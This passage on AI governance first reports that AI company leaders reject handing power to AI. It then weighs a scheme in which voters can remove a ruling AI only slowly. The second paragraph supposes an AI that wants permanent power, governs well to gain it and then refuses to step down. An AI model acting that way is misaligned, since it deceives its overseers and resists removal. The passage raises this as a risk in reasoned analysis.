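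The leaders of AI companies publicly reject handing power to AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will to AI. He has said he favours some kind of joint oversight by elected governments. The article argues that a democratic process would have begun by asking people whether to build such systems at all.

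A country that wanted AI rule could try to guard against both dangers by letting voters remove the AI system, but only slowly. It might require two votes ten years apart, so that a lasting majority could remove the system but someone trying to seize power quickly could not. This would work only if the system stepped down when it lost. Good government during a trial period would be weak evidence that it would, because a system that wanted permanent power would also have a strong reason to govern well until it got it. People would need to inspect the system's goals directly, which nobody can yet do reliably.
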